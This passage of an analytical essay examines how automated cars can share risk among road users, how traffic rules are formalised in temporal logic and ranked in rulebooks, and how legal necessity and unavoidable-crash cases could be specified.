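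Geisslinger and colleagues intend the discount to reduce the weight of a responsible person's risk, never to lead the car to increase that risk. Their published formula does not ensure this, because it divides J_B by n but not J_R. With three people and r_i = 0.5 for the responsible person, her risk has a combined weight of 1/3 − 1/2 in the average and responsibility terms. This is negative, so the planner could lower its cost by endangering her. Geisslinger corrects this in his dissertation by dividing the discount by n as well, which makes the weight (1 − r_i)/n and keeps it positive.

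### Results in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk terms. With equal weights, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar.

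Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with weights from a survey (w_B = 0.53, w_E = 0.12 and w_M = 0.35) and also tested each principle alone. The table gives the harm scores summed over all simulated crashes.

| Planner | Car's own occupants | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists (included in everyone else) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
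| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by nearly half. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one raised harm to the car's occupants by 6% and cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. It also raised harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23 (calculated by subtracting the figures for pedestrians and cyclists from those for "everyone else").

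The figures give little support for combining the principles. Minimising average risk alone produced slightly less total harm than the ethical planner and only slightly more harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but produced over a third more total harm than minimising average risk. Minimising the worst harm alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it allows likely crashes to avoid unlikely severe ones.

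All these differences are based on few crashes. The simulated road users also follow fixed paths, so a vehicle may roll slowly into the back of the automated car where a real driver would have braked. The researchers therefore left the responsibility term out of the tests, so its effect on the road is unknown.

Geisslinger found that the trajectories chosen by different planners usually differ very little, so someone watching a single drive would hardly notice which planner was in use. In some scenarios, however, the positions planned for two seconds ahead under two different principles were more than 10 m apart on average. An examiner would need many drives or a few carefully chosen scenarios to find out how a car shares risk.

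### Learning to share risk

EthicAR, a driving agent that Li and Okhrin presented in August 2025, applies the same ideas through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent earns rewards for progress and smooth driving but must keep a separate risk score below a limit. In its ethical mode, the score gives equal weight to average risk, inequality and worst harm. In its selfish mode, it includes only the car's own risk.

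The risk scores reported earlier, 0.071 for other road users and 0.029 for the car itself, come from the ethical mode at the strictest limit. The selfish mode scored worse on both, at 0.099 and 0.041. Li and Okhrin conclude that concern for others also makes the car safer, which is plausible because a collision usually endangers both parties. But at the loosest limit, the selfish mode gave the car the lower score, 0.025 compared with 0.031. The scores also varied a lot between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the mean of 0.071.

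An ethical cost function does not guarantee ethical driving if training goes badly. Li and Okhrin also trained a version without the network layers that let the agent remember earlier moments. At the strictest limit, this version put others at more risk in ethical mode (0.213) than in selfish mode (0.158).

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026) takes a simpler approach. An "egoistic" cost counts only danger to the car, an "altruistic" cost counts only danger to others, and a "collective" cost is the mean of the two. In an example at a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective planners let that vehicle pass first.

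The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put the car at considerable extra risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. As reported earlier, the collective planner made other road users safer while slightly increasing the car's own risk. The scenarios covered a T-junction, a merge and an American highway, so the results are weak evidence about how a car should pass a cyclist.

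The paper criticises the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for treating risk as the same from everyone's perspective. This criticism is only partly fair. The planner does leave out other people's uncertainty about what the car will do, but it calculates harm separately for each party, so it already accounts for a crash hurting the cyclist more than the passenger.

### Adding up risks to different people

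A defender of option A can say that every serious injury matters equally and that B causes one more per million passes. If everyone were equally likely to be the cyclist, the oncoming driver or the passenger, A would even be in everyone's interest, since it would give each person an average risk of 2.67 per million instead of 3. But some people cycle every day and never ride in an automated car.

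The political philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses across people treats them as a single person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation to be healthier later, because the same person gets the benefit. The cyclist's extra risk in option A benefits the oncoming driver and the passenger, and neither of them compensates her. The oncoming driver could make the same complaint about B, which triples his risk for her sake. His complaint is weaker, though, because his risk under B is 3 per million, while hers under A is 6.

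If we gave absolute priority to the worst-off, we would have to choose B even if it gave each person a risk of 5 instead of 3. B would still have the lower maximum, but for every injury it spared the cyclist, it would cause eight injuries to others. Few people would accept that exchange. A more moderate view is that the cyclist's risk should count for more than other people's, but not infinitely more. In the original example, B is better if her risk counts more than 4/3 times as much as anyone else's. If B gave each person a risk of 5, her risk would have to count more than eight times as much. I find this view more plausible than either extreme, but it requires someone to choose another weight.

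In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that it takes some moral principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. Such conflicts are to be expected, since there would be no reason to combine principles that always agreed. The objection about context is more serious, at least for the maximin principle, because Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where people's whole lives are at stake. Using it to choose a car's position in the road needs a separate defence.

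### The party that brings the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Kauppinen, who argues that dividing risk must take account of people's moral responsibility for creating it. This can count for or against the cyclist. The car brings far more mass and speed into the street than she does, and there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles, which is a reason for people in cars to bear more of the risk, as in option B. But if she moved out without looking, she also helped create the danger, which is a reason to give her risk less weight.

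The discount can change what the car does. Suppose the cyclist has an r_i of 0.5 for breaking a rule and everyone else has 0. With Geisslinger's correction, her risk counts half as much in the average, which falls to 1.67 per million for option A and 2.5 for option B. With the survey weights, and crashes equally severe in both cases, the planner would choose B without the discount and A with it. That switch would double her actual risk from 3 to 6 per million because of a moment's carelessness. A value of 0.5 may well be too high for this mistake, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values for future research.

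One argument for the discount is that it deters pedestrians, who might otherwise step in front of automated cars knowing that the cars will stop. The EU expert group also favoured "creating a culture of responsibility". But the discount can't deter young children. It can only deter other people if they know about it, and a small change in a car's lateral position is hard to notice.

The car also cannot determine why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues, citing Kauppinen, acknowledge that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs morally from someone running for their life. Yet both could have the same reachable set and the same position on camera. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a pothole might look like one who was not paying attention. This seems to me a strong reason to keep any discount for rule-breaking small. The argument from mass is easier to apply because the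 car's own mass is known.

### Equal protection for vulnerable road users

The EU expert group wanted vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as other road users. Geisslinger describes a related recommendation as redressing inequalities in vulnerability. These demands could mean the car must give the same weight to an injury to a cyclist as to an injury to anyone else, which permits option A. They could also mean the cyclist's risk must be no higher than other people's, which requires option B.

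Geisslinger argues that the equality term, together with a harm model that accounts for the cyclist's lack of protection, meets the demand to redress vulnerability. In tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, the ethical planner shifted risk away from vulnerable road users, but they still bore more risk than the car's occupants because crashes hurt them more. On the stricter reading, this shift is an improvement but does not meet the demand.

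Even option B equalises risk only for a single pass. If forty cars overtake the cyclist on her way to work, she runs the risk forty times, while each passenger runs it once. To equalise risk over her whole journey, a specification would have to require cars to give her considerably more room, or let fewer cars pass her. No individual car can calculate how much more room she needs, because it has no record of how many others have already passed her.

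### May a car favour its passengers?

Because manufacturers sell cars to the people who will ride in them, they have an incentive to favour passengers over cyclists and other road users. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that such incentives can lead companies to design algorithms that discriminate between road users. According to Geisslinger, research suggests that people want automated cars in general to minimise overall risk but prefer cars that put their own safety first.

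Two arguments for passenger priority are better than the one from sales. A passenger has handed over control and depends entirely on the operator, which may therefore owe her more care than it owes a stranger. Impartiality could also lead to more injuries overall if people refused to ride in impartial cars and kept driving more dangerous ones themselves.

Passengers have seat belts, airbags and a steel body around them, and they benefit from the trip, while a cyclist they pass has none of these. An operator's special duty to passengers is a good reason to fit better seat belts, but it does not follow that the operator may protect them by passing a cyclist more closely. Taxi drivers also have duties to their passengers, and we would not accept those duties as an excuse for crowding cyclists.

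The simulations suggest that an impartial planner would harm passengers only slightly more than a selfish one. In Geisslinger's table, the ethical planner causes 0.51 more harm to the car's occupants than the selfish planner does, and 0.84 less to everyone else. The selfish planner is better only if harm to an occupant counts more than about 1.65 times as much as harm to another person. If the trade-off were similar in real traffic, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that passengers need priority to be reasonably safe.

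### Who chooses the weights?

Critics can object that nothing justifies the particular weights in these planners. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example, and say that a social consensus should determine the final ones. Even equal weights give the terms unequal influence, because the terms are on different scales. In the street example, the average risk is about 0.000003 while the worst harm might be 0.5, so the maximin term would overwhelm the others without an adjustment.

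The exponent γ makes that adjustment, and Geisslinger chose it empirically to bring the terms into a similar range. With γ = 18, a worst harm of 0.5 gives a cost of about 4 per million, comparable with the risks in the example, but a worst harm of 0.6 gives about 100 per million. On the injury curve used earlier for pedestrians, an impact only 4 or 5 km/h faster raises the harm from 0.5 to 0.6. The choice of γ can therefore affect what the car does more than the weights that people debate.

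Geisslinger tried to let the public choose the weights through a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Each of its nine questions offered two options, with a probability and severity of harm for two people. Participants judged as outside observers who did not know whether they would be affected. Each answer implies an inequality between the weights. In the street example, if the crashes are equally severe in both cases, preferring option B implies that w_E is more than a tenth of w_B.

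This is a clear way to turn opinions into numbers, but it does not show that the opinions are right. Anyone could take part online, so the participants may not represent the people the cars will endanger. The questions also gave probabilities in per cent, and a person's answer about a 50% chance of injury may not reflect what they think about a chance of three in a million. A cyclist who bears more risk because of the result could still ask why other people's preferences should decide that.

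Defenders of these planners reply that every planner has weights, whether or not anyone states them. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a statement from IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that worked on the planner, says ordinary trajectory planning already implicitly determines who is exposed to more risk. Programming a car to keep to the middle of its lane sets how much room a cyclist gets. Leaving risk out of the cost function gives everyone's risk a weight of zero, and in Geisslinger's simulations the planner that did this caused the most harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

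The rewards that Li and Okhrin used are an example of unstated weights. Their agent gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or 10 for hitting a vehicle. Under these rewards alone, a 40% chance of arriving and a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian would score 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, which is better than never setting off. Li and Okhrin surely did not intend this as a moral judgment. Other rewards and the risk limit also shape what the agent learns, but anyone judging the car would want to know these numbers.

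The reply shows that weights are unavoidable, but not that any particular set is fair. It is also a good reason to publish the weights, because people can only dispute a weight they know about. Publishing w_B, w_E and w_M would still not show how the planner trades risk against convenience. The planner adds the risk cost of each valid trajectory to its costs for comfort and lost time, so the car may pass the cyclist more closely if this saves the passenger enough time, as long as the cyclist's risk stays below the maximum. To forbid this, a regulator would have to rank the cyclist's safety above the passenger's time, so that no time saving could outweigh it.

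## Ordering rules that conflict

A regulator who puts the cyclist's safety above the passenger's time has to rank one rule of good driving over another, and many other pairs of rules need ranking too. Suppose the street with the van has a solid centre line. A car must cross the line to overtake the cyclist with 1.5 m to spare. If it overtakes on its own side, it passes her too closely, and if it stays behind her, it holds up the traffic. Before anyone can rank these rules, each must be written in a form that a computer can check.

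### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Traffic codes are written for people, who can fill in what the text leaves open. A code may tell drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance, to brake sharply only when "necessary" and to change lanes "without hindering" anyone. Engineers describe a drive in positions, speeds and accelerations. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues note in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that it is nearly impossible to check such data against vague concepts like "maintaining safe distance".

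*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates the rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and tests them on a public dataset. Matthias Althoff's research group in Munich has formalized rules for motorways and junctions. For motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues had to combine the German traffic regulations with court decisions and an international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, describes the national rules for junctions as ambiguous until someone makes them concrete.

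The group's recent work uses signal temporal logic (STL), which can also measure how badly a drive breaks a rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, include a rule for safe following. Slightly simplified, it is

G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in ⇒ gap ≥ safe gap).

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". So the car must always keep a safe gap from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last ten time steps (two seconds). The exception is reasonable because a driver who cuts in can make the gap too small before the automated car can react.

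To score a drive, the software subtracts the safe gap from the actual gap at each moment and takes the lowest result. At 72 km/h, the RSS formula gave a safe gap of 56.5 m for a car that can brake at 4 m/s² and about 36 m for one that can brake at 6 m/s². If the actual gap shrinks to 50 m, the car breaks the rule by 6.5 m under the first assumption and satisfies it by about 14 m under the second. The formula replaces the vague word "sufficient" with a distance, but that distance depends on a braking figure that somebody has to choose.

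"Without hindering" is harder to translate. For junctions, Halder and colleagues use the rule

G(other vehicle has priority ⇒ ¬in the junction).

The rule is short because it leaves out the difficult part, which is defining "has priority". If every approaching vehicle has priority, however distant, the car may wait indefinitely to turn. If only vehicles less than three seconds away have priority, the car may turn in front of a driver four seconds away, even if she has to ease off the accelerator. A limit on how hard she may have to brake would make the rule precise, but a lawyer could reasonably dispute any particular limit. "Necessary" raises a different problem, because applying it requires comparing what a driver did with what she could have done instead.

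Formulas make legal claims easier to examine. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argue that a car proven to always satisfy the formalised rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. That follows only if a court accepts the way the rules were formalised. A proof based on the 36 m gap would not help a manufacturer much if the judge thought 56 m was the sufficient distance.

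Engineers can also check formalised rules for conflicts before a car is on the road. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton (a diagram of states and permitted changes, with clocks attached) and running several together to find clashes. But Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every possible combination of conflicting rules in advance, so the car needs a general way to resolve conflicts as they arise.

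### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority and a violation score for each rule. The score is zero if the car obeys the rule, and it rises with the seriousness of the violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies. The method forbids no trajectory outright, so when every option breaks some rule, the car can still choose the least bad one.

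In the simplest kind of rulebook, every rule has its own rank. To compare two trajectories, the car starts with the top rule and prefers the trajectory with the lower score. It moves to the next rule only if the scores are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

Here are three ways to deal with the cyclist, scored with invented figures. The oncoming car has passed and the opposite lane is empty. The last column is the weighted sum of the scores, with weights of 10 for the cyclist's room, 5 for the line and 1 for delay.

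| Trajectory | Room missing from the cyclist's 1.5 m | Distance over the solid line | Delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind her | 0 m | 0 m | 20 s | 20 |
| Overtake across the line | 0 m | 1 m | 2 s | 7 |
| Overtake within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 m | 1 s | 8 |

Suppose the strict order ranks giving the cyclist enough room first, not crossing the line second and avoiding delay third. Passing close breaks the first rule and crossing the line breaks the second, so the car waits, whereas it would cross the line under the weighted sum.

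Each method has a weakness. If we halve the weight on the cyclist's room to 5, the close pass scores 4.5 and wins, so a weighted sum can trade her safety for time. The strict order can't do this as long as another trajectory gives her full room, but it makes the car wait behind her whether the delay is twenty seconds or twenty minutes. Ranking delay above the solid-line rule solves that problem, but then the car will also cross a solid line to save a single second.

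Censi and colleagues saw the same effect when they planned a path around a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough space. When they swapped the two rules, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

Very large weights can imitate a strict order, but only in some cases. With weights of 1,000, 100 and 1, the three trajectories score 20, 102 and 701, so the car waits, as it does under the strict order. If waiting takes more than 102 seconds, however, crossing the line again has the lowest score. This illustrates why Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario.

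### When the top rule decides everything

A strict order can give absurd results when two trajectories score almost the same on an important rule. Halder and colleagues compare the violation scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number is for the higher rule. The first trajectory wins by 0.001, even though it violates the lower rule far more. On a street too narrow to give the cyclist her full 1.5 m, a car whose top rule is to give her room would move another metre across the line to give her one more millimetre.

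The problem is worse if the top rule concerns risk. Two trajectories can both give the cyclist all the room the rule requires and so tie at zero violation, but they hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of injury. If "minimise the risk to people" were the top rule, the second rule would therefore almost never apply, and the car would crawl past every parked van whatever the delay. For the other rules to matter, someone has to set a level of risk that counts as zero, or treat small differences in risk as ties.

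Halder and colleagues handle small differences in scores by sorting the scores into steps. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h might then count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while 10 km/h would count as much worse. This removes many absurd results but creates new borderline cases, since two almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. It can also reverse the ranking of two trajectories. In one of their examples, a trajectory with slightly better progress ranks first on the exact scores, but when both progress scores fall within the same step, it ranks below one that does better on the lower-priority rule about staying in lane.

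There are trade-offs even within a single rule. One car might cross the line by a metre and return at once, while another crosses by a metre and stays there. If the score records only the largest distance, both cars score the same. Halder and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum of the breach's size and duration. With the settings in their driving tests, another 0.2 s out of lane counts about as much as another metre over the line. A strict order between rules can avoid comparing a cyclist's safety with a passenger's time, but it doesn't remove the weights within a rule.

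### Rules without a rank

Censi and colleagues allow a rulebook's ranking to be a pre-order, in which some pairs of rules can be unranked and others can rank equally. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a higher-ranked rule.

Some trajectories can't be compared under this definition. In one example, a car can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or leave the lane and give the obstacle more room. The rulebook puts both clearance and lane keeping below the rule against getting stuck, but doesn't rank them against each other. Getting stuck is therefore worse than either way of passing, but the rulebook doesn't determine which way of passing is better.

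Censi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a regulator can settle the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. That makes sense for questions of comfort, such as whether to brake gently or arrive earlier. It is less attractive when the obstacle is a cyclist, because one manufacturer's car could pass her closely while another's crosses the line, and an examiner would have to approve both if they followed the same official rulebook.

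Rulebooks can also be extended. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every existing strict preference between trajectories: adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. So a regulator could publish an international rulebook and let each country refine it in these ways. But a rule for a newly discovered danger often belongs near the top. After the Cruise crash, a sensible rulebook would have gained a rule against moving off with a person under the car, almost certainly ranked above passenger comfort. Adding a high-priority rule can change which trajectory ranks best in situations that engineers have already tested.

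### Who sets the order

The rulebooks in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare rules such as "do not scare farm animals". The only priority they consider beyond dispute is that human safety comes first. They think national and global regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

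Engineers are choosing the order of the rules in the meantime, at least in research, and a single paper can use two different orders. Halder and colleagues first explain their method with an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Making progress ranks above staying in lane, so the car drives around the vehicle. For their larger tests they use twelve rules, in which staying in lane ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. Under that order, the car would wait behind the same vehicle. Staying in lane also ranks just above giving way at junctions, so a car that had to break one of these two rules would fail to give way rather than touch the lane marking.

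This is a minor fault in a paper about computation, and the order would be easy to change. But it shows that the order of rules may get little attention even when everyone can read it. A public debate about 200 rules would face a similar difficulty, because few people could predict what a car would do from a list that long. They would have to judge the order by the driving it produces.

### Finding the best trajectory in time

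Once the order is fixed, the car has to find the trajectory that ranks first. Engineers call the usual method preemptive. It finds the best score on the top rule, holds that score fixed, then finds the best score on the second rule, and continues this way through every rule. The method is slow with many rules, and it can settle on a poor option early because it ignores the lower rules at first.

*Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually changes the weights during the search. The lower-priority rules count for a lot at the beginning, which helps to guide the search, and for almost nothing at the end. On a small test problem, the method found the best solution from all 10,000 random starting points when the weights changed slowly, but from only 2.5% of those points when the weights changed quickly.

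In simulations based on recorded traffic, the new method and the preemptive one tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The preemptive method did worse on average because of a few failures, including two in which the car left the road and stopped. Penlington and colleagues also built 15 versions of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The new method did better in 13, usually by moving into a free lane, while the preemptive method stayed behind the traffic every time.

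"Better" here means better under the chosen order, which ranked arriving on time above staying in lane. In one of the two exceptions, the vehicle that cut in pushed the car onto the shoulder. The new method also had a higher average violation score across all 15 versions on the collision rule, which includes keeping clear of others (0.0038 compared with 0.00006). Someone who cares mainly about the top rule might well prefer the car that stayed in the queue.

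Halder and colleagues (April 2026) turn the strict order into a single number. Their example has one step for a collision, six for lack of progress and three for leaving the lane, and multiplies these scores by 32, 4 and 1. The two lower rules can total at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order exactly when each score has a limited number of steps, but if scores can take any value, no fixed weights can do this for every pair of trajectories.

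They compared their method with the preemptive one in 1,750 simulated scenarios. Their method took 0.38 s on average, and the preemptive method took 4.9 s. The preemptive method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, and in the rest the two methods produced results of almost the same quality. The failure rate was high partly because their implementation of the preemptive method generated random trajectories and discarded any that did not match the scores already fixed.

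The gain in speed is large, but 0.38 s is still longer than the 0.2 s between the simulated car's plans. Halder and colleagues also gave the collision rule only one step, so a scratch and a fatal crash count the same. The planner assumed that other road users would keep a constant velocity, which is a poor assumption for a cyclist about to pull out around a van. The researchers plan tests on real roads.

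### When the law allows a breach

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, argues in the interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (Stanford HAI, 2023) that existing law already settles one important kind of conflict. He and researchers at Ford started from the company's policy of always following the law and asked whether it could apply to an automated car. They studied the traffic code, appeal court decisions and judges' instructions to juries.

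Gerdes concludes that drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which they fulfil by obeying the traffic laws "except when necessary to avoid a collision". If a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when nobody is coming the other way, it may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law. Because of the same duty, the car may not endanger a third person to avoid the collision. It also may not speed just because everyone else does.

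This argument is attractive partly because manufacturers don't have to invent their own ethics. Courts have been judging drivers for over a century, and other road users already know roughly what to expect. However, the argument is one engineer's reading of American law. Courts also usually apply the duty of care to a particular driver after a particular crash, while an engineer has to apply it in advance to every car.

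The argument permits crossing the solid line only when the car must do so to avoid a collision. On the street with the van, the car can avoid hitting the cyclist by staying behind her, so the collision exception doesn't allow it to cross the line just to overtake, however much room it gives her. Nor does the exception apply when an abandoned van blocks the lane, since the car could stop behind it and wait forever. But as Burton and colleagues pointed out, other drivers expect a car to go round such an obstacle and may hit one that doesn't. Some traffic codes allow drivers to cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, and a specification needs that exception as well.

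Under Gerdes's exception, a breach is lawful only if it prevents a collision. A rulebook that ranks giving the cyclist room above staying behind the line is looser, because it lets the car cross the line to give her ten more centimetres even when there is no danger of a collision. To match the exception, the rulebook would need to rank avoiding a collision above staying behind the line, and giving extra room below it.

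### Can "necessary" be formalised?

As a first attempt at a definition, let x be the trajectory the car took and r the rule it broke. The breach was necessary if every available trajectory that scored lower than x on r would have led to a collision. The duty of care adds that x must not have endangered anyone else.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test of this kind for use after a drive. Their software looks for a trajectory the car could have followed that would have violated the ordered rules less. If it finds one, the car fails, and the examiner can look at the better trajectory to see why. A pass is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a better trajectory.

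Whether a car needs to cross the line depends on which trajectories count as available. Suppose the cyclist falls and lies in the road 21 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, the car needs 23 m to stop and would hit her at about 18 km/h, so it must steer across the line into the empty lane. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop after 19 m and would not need to cross the line.

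The test must also specify the moment from which it considers the car's alternatives. From 47 km/h, the car could have stopped in time even with the weaker brakes, so the breach was necessary only if the examiner ignores the approach. The Santa Monica dispute turned on the same point. A reasonable answer is to judge the approach and the swerve separately, so that a car that arrived too fast is still allowed to swerve to save the cyclist but is faulted for its speed. Both judgments then need a standard for what speed counts as careful when approaching someone who might fall.

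The car also has to decide before the outcome is clear, perhaps while the cyclist is only wobbling. If the exception requires certainty that a collision would otherwise occur, the car can hardly ever use it in time. If a 1% chance is enough, the car will often cross the line for people who never fall. The legal phrase doesn't specify a probability, so an engineer has to choose one. An examiner who knows that the cyclist kept her balance should still judge the car by the information it could have had at the time, which complicates the search for a better trajectory.

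The ban on endangering others also needs a numerical threshold. In the earlier example, the RSS distance between the automated car and an oncoming car was about 55 m. If that were the threshold, the automated car would be allowed to cross the line when the oncoming car was 60 m away but not when it was 50 m away, even if crossing was the only way to avoid running over the cyclist. A fixed limit is easy to check, but many people would want the decision to depend on how serious each danger was.

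So "necessary" can be written as a formula once someone has chosen the available trajectories, the starting point, the required probability and how much danger others may face. Those choices could be reasonable, and publishing them would make the exception easier to examine than a driver's claim that she had no choice. Halder and colleagues also recommend that a human safety operator or an automated checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule, with a manoeuvre that at least avoids collisions as the fallback. A human operator could approve driving round the abandoned van, but would be far too slow to respond when the cyclist falls.

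### Orders from people at the scene

People can also suspend the normal rules. Streetsblog's opinion piece mentions a police officer who waves traffic through against the signal and a construction worker who directs cars around an obstruction. It argues that an automated car needs rules for when a person with legitimate authority can override its normal behaviour. Complaints about blocked emergency vehicles show that this situation is common enough to matter.

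The basic rule is easy to write:

G(authorised person gives an order ⇒ the car follows it).

An officer's order should rank above traffic lights and lane markings, but below the rule against hitting people. If an officer waves the car forward while a child is still on the crossing, the car should wait. An order to proceed also makes a red light irrelevant rather than just outranking it, so the car's records should not show a violation that someone later has to excuse.

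Deciding whether the rule applies is the hard part, because there is no formula for recognising an authorised person, just as there is none for a pedestrian. A uniform or a reflective vest is useful evidence, but cyclists wear reflective vests too, and a volunteer at a crash may have no uniform. Gestures are also incomplete. A worker who waves a car into the opposite lane rarely indicates how far it should go before it returns, so the car has to infer this from the cones and the other traffic.

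A car can make the mistake of ignoring a real firefighter, or of obeying someone with no authority who sends it through a red light. One cautious policy would be for the car to stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but require much stronger evidence before breaking a traffic rule on someone's instructions. This would limit the harm an impostor could do on the road, but it would also let almost anyone stop a car and trap its passenger. A car that stops to check an officer's authority may also block the ambulance the officer is trying to let through.

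A remote helper who can see the scene through the car's cameras could resolve some of these cases. The Streetsblog piece calls for such helpers to have defined powers, and for regulators to know which actions a helper can authorise, how the company records them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. It also calls for manufacturers to show in tests what the car does when an order conflicts with ordinary rules and when the car's confidence falls. These requirements are sensible, and a tester could check most of them with an actor in a police uniform. To set a pass mark, though, a regulator would still have to decide how many impostors a car may obey for each real officer it ignores.

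## Unavoidable crashes and learning from human judgments

Sometimes every available action breaks the same rule. Suppose the child steps out from behind the van too late for the car to stop, while the cyclist is alongside and the oncoming car fills the other lane. Every trajectory now hits someone. A rulebook with "do not hit people" at the top still ranks the trajectories by the violation score it assigns to each collision. If that score is the energy the crash transfers to human bodies, as Censi and colleagues suggested, the car hits whoever would absorb the least energy, which few people would have guessed from reading the rule.

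Somebody has to decide whether the specification needs a separate clause for crashes the car cannot avoid. Philosophers usually approach this through the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. In the version for automated cars, software replaces the driver, and the passenger is often one of the possible victims. Nyholm (2023) writes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers disagree about how useful the comparison is.

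### Why a specification might need a crash clause

Better technology will not remove every such crash, as the example of the car boxed in on the motorway showed. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can steer off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus swings back. He suggests comparing the options by total risk, which is again the sum of probability times severity. The table uses invented figures for his example, where 1 is the worst harm a person can suffer.

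| Option | Chance of a crash | Harm to the car's passenger | Harm to each person on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer off the bridge | 100% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 100% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Squeeze past | 90% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If only the driver is on the bus, the totals are 0.8 for driving off the bridge, 0.45 for hitting the bus and 0.72 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. With twenty people on board, they are 0.8, 1.4 and 2.43, so the car drives its passenger off the bridge. The choice changes at eight people. If the car estimates an even chance that a bus carrying only its driver will swing back, squeezing past scores 0.4 and becomes the best option. The car would therefore have to count the people on the bus through its windscreen and predict what the driver will do, all within a fraction of a second.

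Goodall calls the severity scores the most morally difficult part of the calculation. A car that minimises total harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes serious injury less likely. Many people would find it unfair to punish the rider who took precautions. Goodall therefore wants developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on broad rules first, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. Where those rules conflict or don't apply, the car should "brake and evade".

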